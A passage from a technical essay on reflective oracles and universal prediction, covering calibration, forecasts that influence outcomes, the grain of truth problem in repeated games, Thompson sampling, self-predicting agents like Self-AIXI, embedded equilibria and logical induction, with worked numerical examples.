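A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it assigns a probability near 0.7 happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Dawid proved that a Bayesian predictor assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, but that probability comes from its own model, which may be wrong about the world. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor satisfies a form of calibration on every sequence, including those that no oracle machine can produce.

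The theorem gives each forecast p a weight w(p) between 0 and 1, where w is a computable function. To test forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, we can let w be 1 in most of that range and fall steadily to 0 near its ends. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average of the errors (actual bit minus forecast) converges to 0. The weighted share of 1s then gets as close as we like to the range 0.6 to 0.7.

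To see why, suppose that 1s kept occurring more often than these forecasts implied. A revision of the predictor could multiply the probability of a 1 by 1 + y × w(p) × (1 − p) and that of a 0 by 1 − y × w(p) × p, for some small positive y. The two probabilities would still sum to 1, and the revision's advantage over the original predictor would grow without limit, contradicting the log-loss bound. The same argument with a negative y rules out the opposite bias. If y is 0.01, the advantage is at most 100 bits and the total weight is one million, then the average error is at most about 0.017.

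Kusum notes that Garrabrant and four co-authors proved related results for logical induction. For logical inductors, full convergence of the average error depends on a condition about feedback. In Kusum's setting, the predictor sees each bit before forecasting the next.

Calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. A predictor that always forecasts 0.5 on the sequence 010101… is perfectly calibrated but learns nothing. The reflective predictor is calibrated and also learns the alternation, because the alternating sequence is one of its hypotheses.

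### Recovering every hypothesis from the forecasts

The class contains every hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. Kusum also asks whether it contains only those hypotheses.

Dominance isn't enough to guarantee this. For any predictor that gives every string a positive probability, Kusum constructs another distribution that gives every string between half and twice that probability, but that no program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. The construction uses an infinite bit sequence that no program can compute from the forecasts either. After n − 1 ones followed by a zero, the new distribution doubles the predictor's odds of a 1 if the nth bit of the sequence is 1, and halves them otherwise. A program that could compute the new distribution from the forecasts could therefore recover the sequence by comparing the odds.

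But some predictor in the class makes every hypothesis recoverable. It stores each machine's completed probability p as the forecast 1/3 + p/3. Kusum shows that it gives every string at least a third of the original predictor's probability, so its total log loss is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits higher. It therefore dominates the class, and programs can compute exactly the members of the class from its forecasts. Describing a hypothesis through these forecasts takes the same number of bits, up to a constant, as describing it by an oracle machine. Recovering a hypothesis may require forecasts for histories that never occur.

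Kusum leaves open whether the original predictor already has this property, and whether any predictor in the class dominates all the hypotheses but lacks it. The counterexample doesn't settle the second question because its distribution may lie outside the class.

The rival oracle in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* answers questions about a single universal predictor. It is also not known whether more than one such predictor can be consistent with the same choice of weights.

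### Worlds that react to the forecast

We derive the following result, which Kusum doesn't state, from the log-loss bound. Let p be the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1. Suppose the world reads p and then produces a 1 with probability f(p), where f is a computable function.

A program can compute this world's probabilities from the predictor's forecasts, so the world is one of the hypotheses. The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds the world's by at most B bits, where B is the length of a description of f plus a constant. If the world produces the bits, each f(p) is the true probability, and the predictor's expected extra loss on each bit is at least 2(f(p) − p)² in natural-log units. The expected sum of (f(p) − p)² over all bits is therefore at most B × (ln 2)/2.

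Because this sum is finite, the gap between p and f(p) shrinks to 0 with probability 1. A computable function of real numbers is continuous, so the forecasts get arbitrarily close to the fixed points of f, where the forecast equals the probability it brings about.

If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, a forecast of 0.9 makes the true probability 0.74, and a forecast of 0.1 makes it 0.26, so both are wrong. The only fixed point is 0.5. The gap between the forecast and the true probability is 0.4 times the distance from p to 0.5, so the forecasts must converge to 0.5. If B is 100, the expected sum of squared distances from 0.5 is at most 35/0.16, or about 220.

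Another example is f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which exaggerates the forecast. A forecast of 0.7 makes the true probability 0.784, and a forecast of 0.3 makes it 0.216. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The bound shows that the forecasts approach these three values, but not which one. The world may eventually produce almost only 0s, almost only 1s, or fair coin flips, and the predictor would be accurate in each case.

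The ambiguity remains even after the predictor learns which world it is in. Suppose the predictor is an exact mixture, this world has 99% of the weight, and the other hypotheses forecast 0.5 on average. The forecast must then satisfy p = 0.99 × f(p) + 0.005, which has solutions near 0.005, 0.5 and 0.995. The equation doesn't determine which solution the oracle's answers produce. The bound also allows forecasts that jump repeatedly between fixed points, since a direct jump need not create a large gap.

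The argument fails if f has a jump, for example if the next bit is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This f has no fixed point, and no program can compute it from approximations of p, because no finite precision can distinguish a p of exactly 0.5 from one slightly below it. The world is not in the class, because the gap between p and f(p) would then have to shrink to 0, and it is always at least 0.5. The contrary world W of Fallenstein and colleagues avoids this problem because it consults the oracle, which can answer at random when the forecast is exactly 0.5.

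In the world with the jump, calibration still makes the forecasts converge to 0.5, even though each forecast completely determines the next bit. To show this, we give weight 1 to forecasts below 0.4 and let the weight fall steadily to 0 at 0.45. Every forecast with positive weight is below 0.45 and is followed by a 1, so its error is more than 0.55. If the total weight were infinite, calibration would require the weighted average error to converge to 0, which it can't. The total weight is therefore finite, so only finitely many forecasts are below 0.4. The same argument works above 0.5 and with any smaller margin.

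## Agents that learn about one another and about themselves

In one-shot games, agents that consult a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium if they have each other's source code. Without the source code, each player has to learn how the others behave by observing their actions. This resembles predicting a sequence of bits, except that each player acts on its predictions while the others try to predict those actions.

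### The grain of truth problem

In an infinitely repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round. A strategy gives the probabilities of a player's next action after every possible history. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over its opponents' strategies, updates it after each round, and plays a best response to the resulting beliefs. A best response maximizes the player's expected discounted sum of rewards, in which later rounds count for less.

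Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players come to play almost like a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually follow. This condition is hard to meet because the others are also choosing best responses to their own beliefs, so a suitable class of strategies must include best responses to beliefs about that same class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class with this property.

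Wyeth and colleagues retell an example of Kalai and Lehrer's, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with "grim trigger" strategies. The grim strategy with limit n, which may be infinite, cooperates for the first n rounds and then defects forever, but if anyone defects earlier, it defects from then on. Suppose both players believe that the other follows some grim strategy. Once anyone has defected, both expect defection forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first. For example, a patient player who is nearly sure that the opponent will first defect in round 6 does best to defect first in round 5, which is the grim strategy with limit 4. Whatever the prior, some best response is also a grim strategy, so the class of grim strategies has the required property.

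Leike and colleagues point out that adding Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action, destroys this property. For example, the payoffs can be the same as in the one-shot game, where each player gets 0.7 for joint cooperation and 0.2 for joint defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. A player believes that the opponent is 90% likely to be playing the grim strategy with limit 1 and 10% likely to be playing Tit-for-Tat.

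After both players cooperate in round 1, the grim opponent will defect in round 2, so defecting against it gains 0.2. Defecting against Tit-for-Tat gains 0.3 immediately, but Tit-for-Tat will then defect in round 3, where a player who goes back to cooperating gets 0 instead of 0.7. This loses 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the net loss is 0.365. On average, defecting in round 2 gains 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.365, or about 0.14.

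The opponent's action in round 2 then reveals which strategy it follows. If it is Tit-for-Tat, the player should return to cooperation. This plan is worth about 5.42 in total, and no strategy in the enlarged class is worth more than 5.28, so the best response is outside the class. No strategy in the class follows this plan, because grim strategies never return to cooperation and Tit-for-Tat would not have defected in round 2.

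We could add the new strategy too, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why this process may never end. Enlarging one player's class changes that player's beliefs and its best response. The other player's class may not contain the new response, and enlarging that class changes the other player's best response in turn. We need a class that is already a fixed point of this process.

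If each player considers only the strategy that the other plays in some equilibrium, the condition holds but nobody learns anything. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but there are uncountably many strategies, so no prior can give every one of them positive probability. The class of all computable strategies is countable, but a best response to a mixture of them is usually not computable, so it falls outside the class.

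### A class that contains its own best responses

The solution is to fix a reflective oracle and take the class of all strategies that a probabilistic oracle machine can play using that oracle. This class includes Tit-for-Tat and every other computable strategy. Since the oracle completes machines that may run forever, a program can list the whole class.

The class also contains a strategy that dominates all the others, and it is built in the same way as the universal predictor. A player can use this dominant strategy to forecast each opponent. An oracle machine can then compute the player's environment, which consists of the game and the forecast opponents.

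It remains to show that the best response to these beliefs is in the class. The value of an action is the expected discounted reward if the player takes it and acts optimally afterwards. A machine can calculate this value over a finite number of rounds by working backwards, averaging over what might happen and choosing the better action at each of the player's moves. Later rounds make little difference because their rewards are discounted. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the next 100 rounds makes up less than 0.003% of the largest possible total. So the machine can calculate the value to any precision by including enough rounds.

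Approximations can't settle ties, so the player compares the actions with an oracle query, as in one-shot games. The best response is therefore an oracle machine, and the dominant strategy gives it a grain of truth. If two actions tie, the oracle may randomize. A deterministic best response also always exists, but Leike and colleagues note that it typically lies outside the class.

The same method works for players who do know each other's programs, in games of any length. Wyeth and colleagues show that the resulting strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, so they remain optimal even after histories with probability zero. Players who have to learn don't achieve this, because they get no evidence about histories that never occur.

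### Learning in a known repeated game

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to players who see everybody's actions and know their own payoffs, but not necessarily each other's. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who use the dominant strategy as their forecast of each opponent satisfy the theorem's conditions. For every ε above 0, their play therefore eventually stays ε-close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, with probability 1. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Play is ε-close if the probabilities of what happens next are nearly the same, except after a set of unlikely histories.

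In the proof, each player's forecast dominates the others' real strategies, so its probabilities for the whole future converge to the true ones. Each player then best-responds to beliefs that are nearly right about everything that will actually happen, but may be wrong about how opponents would react to actions the player never takes. Kalai and Lehrer showed that some approximate equilibrium still produces nearly the same play. In this equilibrium, opponents respond to a player's unexpected action as that player believes they would.

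In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. A Bayesian player never has a positive reason to randomize, but the oracle's answers to queries about tied actions are random.

The theorem concerns equilibria of the whole repeated game, and there may be many of them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent defection is an equilibrium, and so is permanent cooperation between patient players who punish any defection. The players' priors and the choice of oracle affect which equilibrium they reach.

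### Learning when the game is unknown

Players may also have to learn the game itself. Leike and colleagues consider players who see only their own actions, observations and rewards, and don't know the rules or even that other players exist. Each has a prior over all environments that an oracle machine can compute, including some that contain the real opponents. Its beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, but a Bayesian player may still perform badly forever.

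The reason is a prior that discourages exploration. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players play repeated Matching Pennies without knowing which game it is. Player 1, who wins when the pennies match, keeps repeating heads, heads, tails. Player 2 always shows heads and wins only a third of the rounds. It would win every round by showing tails, tails, heads, but its prior assigns a high probability, say 90%, to receiving reward 0 forever after any departure from always showing heads. The expected reward from departing is therefore at most 0.1 per round, which is less than 1/3, so player 2 never tries it and never finds out that the belief is false. With a similar prior, player 1 keeps to its pattern and wins two thirds of the rounds, although always showing heads would win them all.

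Both players predict their rewards correctly and respond optimally to their beliefs, but they are not near an equilibrium. This can't happen when the game is known, because player 2 would know that playing tails beats a player who avoids tails. Even without predicting player 1, it could win half the rounds on average by flipping a fair coin.

Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson, makes players explore. It repeats these steps:

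1. Draw one environment at random, using the current beliefs as probabilities.
2. Follow the best strategy for that environment until the rewards still to come count for only a small fraction of the total.
3. Update the beliefs on everything observed, and draw again.

The fraction in step 2 shrinks toward zero as the game goes on. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a fraction of 0.1 means the player follows the strategy for 22 rounds, and a fraction of 0.01 means 44. The longer run gives the strategy time to produce results before the player drops it.

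Suppose player 2 uses this method with the same prior. Each draw has a 10% chance of picking an environment without the punishment. If the best strategy in that environment departs from always showing heads, the player will follow it after about ten draws on average. It then finds that it isn't punished and rules out every environment in which it would have been. A Bayes-optimal player takes the possible punishment into account when evaluating every plan, whereas a Thompson sampler sometimes acts as if there were no punishment.

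Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected difference between the best achievable value and the value of the player's strategy tends to 0. If all players use it, the probability that any given player is within ε of a best response therefore tends to 1. With the limit-computable oracle, these strategies are also limit-computable.

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
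|---|---|---|
| What players know | Their own payoffs and everyone's past actions | Their own past actions, observations and rewards |
| How they choose | Exact best response to their beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| What converges | With probability 1, play stays near that of an approximate equilibrium from some round on | The probability that each player is near a best response tends to 1 |

The result for unknown games allows occasional lapses to continue forever, provided they become rare. It also compares each player with the best outcome still possible given the history so far. If the punishment had been real, exploring would have triggered it, and every later action would have counted as optimal because none could improve the outcome.

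Convergence also does not imply a good outcome for the group. Leike stresses that two Thompson samplers may not learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since always defecting is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and chance.

### Corrections to the first solution

Leike and colleagues stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem follows immediately for Bayesian players in known repeated games. According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, that paper did not construct the required class of strategies or prove that the theorem's conditions hold. It focused on unknown games, where the hypotheses are environments. Wyeth and colleagues construct the class, find its dominant member and prove that the conditions hold.

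It also removes the condition, claimed in the earlier paper, that all players must know that the others are Bayesian. They don't need to know this because a player's forecast dominates every strategy in the class, whether or not that strategy is a best response to anything.

Thompson sampling needs a stricter condition on the prior than universal prediction does. The universal predictor can use Solomonoff's weights because it needs only some mixture that dominates every hypothesis. A Thompson sampler has to draw a particular environment, so it needs each weight separately. If the weights sum to less than 1, the draw may never finish. Wyeth and colleagues considered letting the oracle complete each weight, but it is unclear whether the completed weights would sum to 1. Their proof therefore requires weights that sum to 1 and that a program can compute to any precision.

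### Why the impossibility results do not apply

Several theorems had suggested that no such solution could exist. Nachbar's applies to repeated games like Matching Pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and predictable play is costly. As Wyeth and colleagues present it, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
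- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of two actions, give another strategy in the class.
- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class that always picks an action to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The oracle-computable strategies fail the third condition, which Nachbar calls purity. A counterexample is a strategy that works through a numbered list of all oracle machines. In round t, it queries the oracle to find which of two actions machine t will probably take, then takes the other. If machine t is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each eventually takes an action to which this strategy gives probability zero, and none can serve as its deterministic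 substitute.

For their theorem, Foster and Young add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each of the players' payoffs. In Matching Pennies, a player has a reason to randomize only if its beliefs make heads and tails exactly equal in value. With probability 1, the altered payoffs rule out such a tie, so rational players make definite choices. If they also learned to predict each other, the player about to lose a round would foresee the loss and switch. Foster and Young conclude that such players neither learn to predict each other nor approach an equilibrium.

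Wyeth and colleagues give two replies. First, payoffs in their setting must be computable, and a draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being computable because there are only countably many computable numbers. Second, they argue that the oracle can make the two actions exactly equal in value. A player's forecast includes hypotheses whose machines sometimes run forever, and how the oracle completes these hypotheses affects the exact forecast.

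A calculation that isn't in the paper suggests that the oracle can produce ties even without completing any machines. Suppose both players care only about the current round, and each gives 90% weight to hypotheses that match the opponent's real strategy. Player 1's other hypotheses give heads an average probability of 0.7, and player 2's give it 0.4. If player 1 shows heads with probability x and player 2 with probability y, then player 1 forecasts heads from player 2 with probability 0.9y + 0.07, and player 2 forecasts heads from player 1 with probability 0.9x + 0.04.

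If player 1's forecast were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads. Player 2 would then forecast heads with probability 0.94 and always show tails, which would make player 1's forecast 0.07, a contradiction. A forecast below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so player 1's forecast is exactly 1/2 and y is about 0.478. Player 2 is therefore randomizing, so its forecast is also exactly 1/2 and x is about 0.511. Each player's actual behavior offsets the error in the other's beliefs. As the players learn, the 90% rises toward 100%, and both probabilities approach 1/2.

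In games like this one, the convergence result for Bayesian players depends entirely on exact ties. The oracle can create ties for every computable payoff, because the machines it answers questions about include the players with that payoff. But if we fix the oracle and then draw a payoff from a continuous distribution, no machine can compute that payoff, even with the oracle, so the player can't put it into a query and the best response may lie outside the class. Foster and Young's theorem therefore still applies to players with such payoffs.

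The argument is weaker if we require only approximate rationality. A player who randomizes whenever two values are close doesn't need an exact tie and loses little reward. Ties are also unnecessary when players can settle on definite actions, as in a game where both want to make the same choice.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI uses a version of Solomonoff induction to learn how its environment responds to its actions, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. It has no beliefs about its own future behavior, because it plans what to do. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that does have such beliefs. It keeps one mixture over environments and another over strategies that it might be following. It values each action by assuming that its later actions will follow the second mixture's forecast, then takes the action with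 the highest value.

Some game-playing programs, such as MuZero, work in a similar way. They search through possible continuations to find good moves, train a network to predict the search results, and use that network to guide later searches. Self-AIXI replaces the search entirely with prediction. If the agent learns that it keeps choosing the best action given its forecasts, its forecasts come to include these choices. Catt and colleagues argued that under certain conditions Self-AIXI would eventually do as well as AIXI.

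One condition was that Self-AIXI's second mixture include its own strategy, but they didn't give a class of strategies where this is true. Reflective oracles provide one. Wyeth and colleagues let the second mixture be the dominant oracle-computable strategy. An oracle machine can then calculate the value of each action to any precision and use a query to pick the better one. Self-AIXI's strategy is therefore in the class, and the agent can learn to predict itself. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle, but consider it sensible for one agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings.

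Another condition, called "reasonable off-policy", is still a problem. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates it with an example suggested by the forum user Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims well, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim. Self-AIXI jumps only if it assigns a probability above 0.5 to swimming once it is in the water. If it starts with a probability of 0.4, it stays on the island and never gets the evidence that would correct its forecast. The condition in effect assumes that the agent already knows it would swim.

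But an agent that always expects to follow its plans has a different weakness. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms corrupts its circuits and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

### Actions as evidence

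Self-AIXI uses only its actions to update its beliefs about itself, and only its observations to update its beliefs about the environment. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use a single mixture over "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings, so an agent's own action is evidence about everything else, including what similar agents will do. The paper argues that a preference for simple hypotheses encourages this reasoning. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, because a program can describe the shared strategy once and use it twice.

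For such an agent's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, its hypotheses must include universes with other agents of the same kind. The paper achieves this with reflective oracles or, alternatively, with the reflective universal inductor, the predictor behind the paper's rival oracle. The inductor's hypotheses are programs that can query its forecasts, so they include universes where several agents use it to predict each other.

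Agents of this kind needn't approach a Nash equilibrium, but the paper proves that in known repeated games they come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best one according to its own beliefs, which may treat its action as evidence about the others' actions but must give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens. If the agents' beliefs treat all strategies as independent, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's. In more general environments, the paper proves convergence only to a correlated version of the equilibrium, because agents see different things and these private histories work like a mediator's private recommendations.

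Cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium. Suppose an agent believes that both players will cooperate, with probability 1 − ε, or both will defect, with probability ε. If it learned that it was going to defect, it would conclude that the other player would too, so cooperating looks better. As ε tends to 0, the agent becomes certain of mutual cooperation, but still believes that if it defected, the other player would too. Since both always cooperate, nothing contradicts this belief.

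The paper also works out how two identical agents might learn to cooperate. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. At the start, each assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy and 1 − α to the other's strategy being drawn independently from the same prior. All strategies in the prior are deterministic.

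Let β be an agent's current probability that the other is a copy. If the agent decides to cooperate instead of defect, its probability that the other cooperates rises by β. The other's cooperation adds 2 to the agent's reward, so the agent's expected reward rises by 2β. Cooperating also lowers the agent's reward by 1 whatever the other does, so the agent cooperates when β is above one half.

Each round of mutual defection raises β, because two copies are certain to act alike, whereas two independent strategies may not. Let m be the prior probability that a strategy defects in every round so far against an opponent who also always defects. The agents start cooperating once α exceeds m/(1 + m). If α is 0.1, this happens when m falls below 1/9. But m never falls below the prior probability of strategies that defect forever. If that probability is 0.05, agents with α = 0.1 eventually cooperate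 forever, while agents with α = 0.04 defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, so whether the agents cooperate depends on the prior.

An opponent that only looked like a copy of the agent would gain little. If it kept defecting when the agent first cooperated, the agent would lose 1 in that round, then defect from then on because the mismatch had ruled out the copy hypothesis.

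The paper's other concept, the embedded equilibrium, tests each agent's strategy against the other agents' actual strategies instead of private beliefs. To evaluate an action that an agent never takes, we need a rule for how the others would differ if the agent took it. Classical game theory holds their strategies fixed. The paper instead uses a probability distribution over permitted universes, which all agents know. This distribution comes from outside the theory, for example from the fact that the agents are copies. The case for cooperation is only as strong as the case for that distribution, and a distribution that treats the agents as independent would make them defect.

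### One mixture or two

Wyeth also studies an agent with a single mixture over its actions and observations. The agent conditions on each available action and takes the one with the highest expected reward. With ordinary Solomonoff induction, the agent's actions may be too complex for the mixture, so it may never learn to predict them. Using a reflective oracle puts the agent's strategy among the mixture's hypotheses.

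Wyeth finds that, given the oracle, this single mixture and the product of Self-AIXI's two mixtures dominate each other, meaning that the probabilities they give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. Wyeth concludes that the choice between them makes surprisingly little difference, which is right for predicting what actually happens, since both converge to the truth. But a constant factor can have a lasting effect on decisions. In the example with copies, the priors with α = 0.1 and α = 0.04 also differ by at most a constant factor, yet one leads to permanent cooperation and the other to permanent defection.

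Wyeth hoped to prove that an agent of this kind does nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing the same way. The post now marks this theorem as broken. The proof assumed that the agent values untaken actions correctly, but it may undervalue them, as the agent on the island undervalues jumping. Wyeth suggests that cooperative oracles might help, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated. It is also an open question what happens when such an agent reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its next action. The mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent can always condition on the alternatives, but its beliefs about them may rest on very unlikely hypotheses.

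Oracle-based induction also gives answers to puzzles about an observer's place in the world. In a puzzle from Nick Bostrom, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man with a black beard. If it lands heads, it creates two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. They wake in dark rooms. A hypothesis has to specify which man's observations the predictor is receiving. If this takes one extra bit after heads, the weights are 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for each man after heads. A man should then give tails a probability of 1/2 in the dark, and 2/3 after seeing that his beard is black. A rule that favors worlds with more observers would give 1/3 and 1/2 instead. The answers depend on how many bits it takes to single out an observer, and in other puzzles they also depend on the oracle. Suppose that pressing a button creates many people who can't tell whether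 they are the original, and that pressing it is harmful only if the original does it. Someone who expects to press it will conclude that they are probably a copy and press it, while someone who expects not to will conclude that they are probably the original and refrain. Both outcomes are consistent, and the choice of oracle determines which one occurs.

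## What the idealization says about predictors that can be built

The results so far assume that every machine consults the same oracle, that the oracle randomizes only in exact ties, that machines get information about each other only through threshold queries, and that correct answers require no computation. No predictor we could build meets all these conditions. In some cases it is enough to meet them approximately, but in others a tiny departure can change the outcome completely.

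### Exact ties

A reflective oracle must always answer 1 if a machine's probability of outputting 1 is above the threshold p, even by one part in a billion. A real device can't be that precise. It could instead answer 1 with a probability that rises steeply from 0 at p − δ to 1 at p + δ.

An agent that relies on this device has an expected loss of at most δ/4. Let g be the difference between the expected utilities of its two actions. The comparison machine E outputs 1 with a probability that differs from 1/2 by g/2, so if g is below 2δ, the agent takes the worse action with probability 1/2 − g/(4δ). If g is larger, it always takes the better one. The expected loss is therefore g × (1/2 − g/(4δ)) when g is below 2δ, which is largest at g = δ. With δ = 0.01, this is at most 0.0025 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. With such a ramp, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that consistent answers exist for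 any finite game. Each player is then within 0.0025 of a best response, so the link to Nash equilibrium holds approximately.

The randomness is harder to replace. Most software gets its random numbers from a deterministic generator that starts from a number called a seed. An opponent who knows the seed can calculate every coin flip in advance and win every round of Matching Pennies, so the flips have to be unpredictable to anyone who might exploit them.

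### Reacting to a published number

Real forecasters usually publish a number, and their readers can react to it however they like. If a program reads the number and then does the opposite of what the forecaster predicted, no number the forecaster publishes can be accurate.

Large groups of people are easier to forecast. Suppose 1,000 commuters read a forecast of what share of them will use a bridge, and each uses it only if the forecast is below a personal limit. If no two have the same limit, the share who use the bridge falls in steps of 0.001 as the forecast rises, so some forecast is correct to within 0.001.

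When there is only one reader, the forecaster can add noise to make a consistent forecast possible. For example, if a program outputs 1 when the published number is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise, every forecast without noise is wrong. Suppose the forecaster instead chooses a number v and publishes a number drawn uniformly at random from within 0.05 of it. When v is about 0.318, the published number falls below 0.3 with probability v, so v is the program's probability of outputting 1. If a reader averages several noisy numbers, its output probability changes more sharply with v, but still continuously, so a consistent v still exists.

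The contradiction returns if the reader can get v itself, before the noise is added. This is hard to prevent when the predictor is an ordinary program, because anyone with a copy can run it and stop before that step. A reflective oracle doesn't have this weakness, because machines can query it but not inspect it.

### One oracle for everyone

Wyeth and colleagues doubt that separate players would share an oracle, and nothing in the players' reasoning explains why they would all reach the same fixed point. They find a shared oracle more plausible for self-prediction, for members of one culture, and for parts of one mind.

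In these cases, the parties share something that could settle the ambiguous questions. For example, people who grew up in the same country expect each other to drive on the same side of the road. But a shared culture settles only questions that come up often, while a reflective oracle settles every question about every machine, including questions about games that nobody has played.

AI systems may have a similar common source. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that several AIs may be built from the same base model, and that agents may independently arrive at similar strategies for similar tasks. Two identical copies with the same input and random numbers would give the same answer. But players in a game usually have different roles and have seen different things, so even copies may resolve an ambiguous question differently.

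The assumption of a common oracle matters less when the other players are ordinary programs that always stop, because an ideal predictor can learn to predict them whichever reflective oracle it uses. The ideal agents need a common oracle only to predict each other. Kusum's calibration result holds on every sequence, so it applies even if the data come from machines with a different oracle.

### What consistency costs

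A program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, but it cannot determine when its guesses are accurate. Other approaches to self-reference must also give up either consistency or computability.

Tarski proved in 1936 that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could write a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* presents the 2013 result of Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, which MIRI described as a "loophole" in this theorem. The result replaces truth with probability, in a language with a symbol P for the probabilities that the system assigns to its own sentences. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, the system must assign probability 1 to the statement that it does. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth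 in Probabilistic Logic* calls this kind of condition a weakened reflection principle.

Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 0.8". If P(G) were below 0.8, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.8, the system would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 0.8. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.799 and 0.801, but only 0.8 to P(G) being below 0.8. It can determine its own probabilities to any precision but not exactly, like a machine that runs a binary search with a reflective oracle. The existence proof again uses a fixed-point theorem and doesn't show how to compute the probabilities.

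Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine how far such probabilities can be made computable. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's requirements that the language be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and that the probabilities be accessible enough for a learning machine to use. One well-known framework gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, and therefore to no false one. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can then define the probabilities, so no program can compute them.

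Mercier and colleagues then weaken the framework so that the probabilities only have to respect what the axioms prove. Some such probabilities can be defined in arithmetic, but they can't be computed, for the same reason that a reflective oracle can't be. If a program could estimate them, another program could estimate its own probability of outputting 0, then do the opposite of what the estimate favors. That program always stops, so the axioms prove what it outputs and the probabilities must agree, which makes the estimate wrong.

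A computable method must therefore cover fewer sentences or tolerate some inconsistency. Mercier and colleagues consider covering only sentences whose quantifiers range up to a stated limit, but reject this restriction as too severe.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction assigns probabilities that may be inconsistent at any given time and gradually makes them consistent. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four co-authors, treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. Each day, the method publishes new prices and a theorem prover adds to its list of proved sentences.

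A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell, given the prices. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

The algorithm that meets this condition simulates many traders and combines them into one. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because each trader's orders must depend continuously on the prices. A program can find good enough approximations by search, since only finitely many sentences matter each day.

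In a series of liar sentences, the nth sentence states that its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If that price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer gains 30 cents per share. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and a seller gains 90 cents per share. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows.

Traders could still profit near 80 cents. At a price of 79.99 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer would gain 20.01 cents. At 80.01 cents, it is false and a seller would gain 80.01 cents. But a trader whose orders change continuously with the price can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents. The price gets so close to 80 cents that efficient traders can't tell which side it is on. The proportion of true sentences so far keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%.

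Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks you how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this same claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, your probability should fall, and if you become confident that you won't, it should rise. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

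### Consistency in the limit and consistency now

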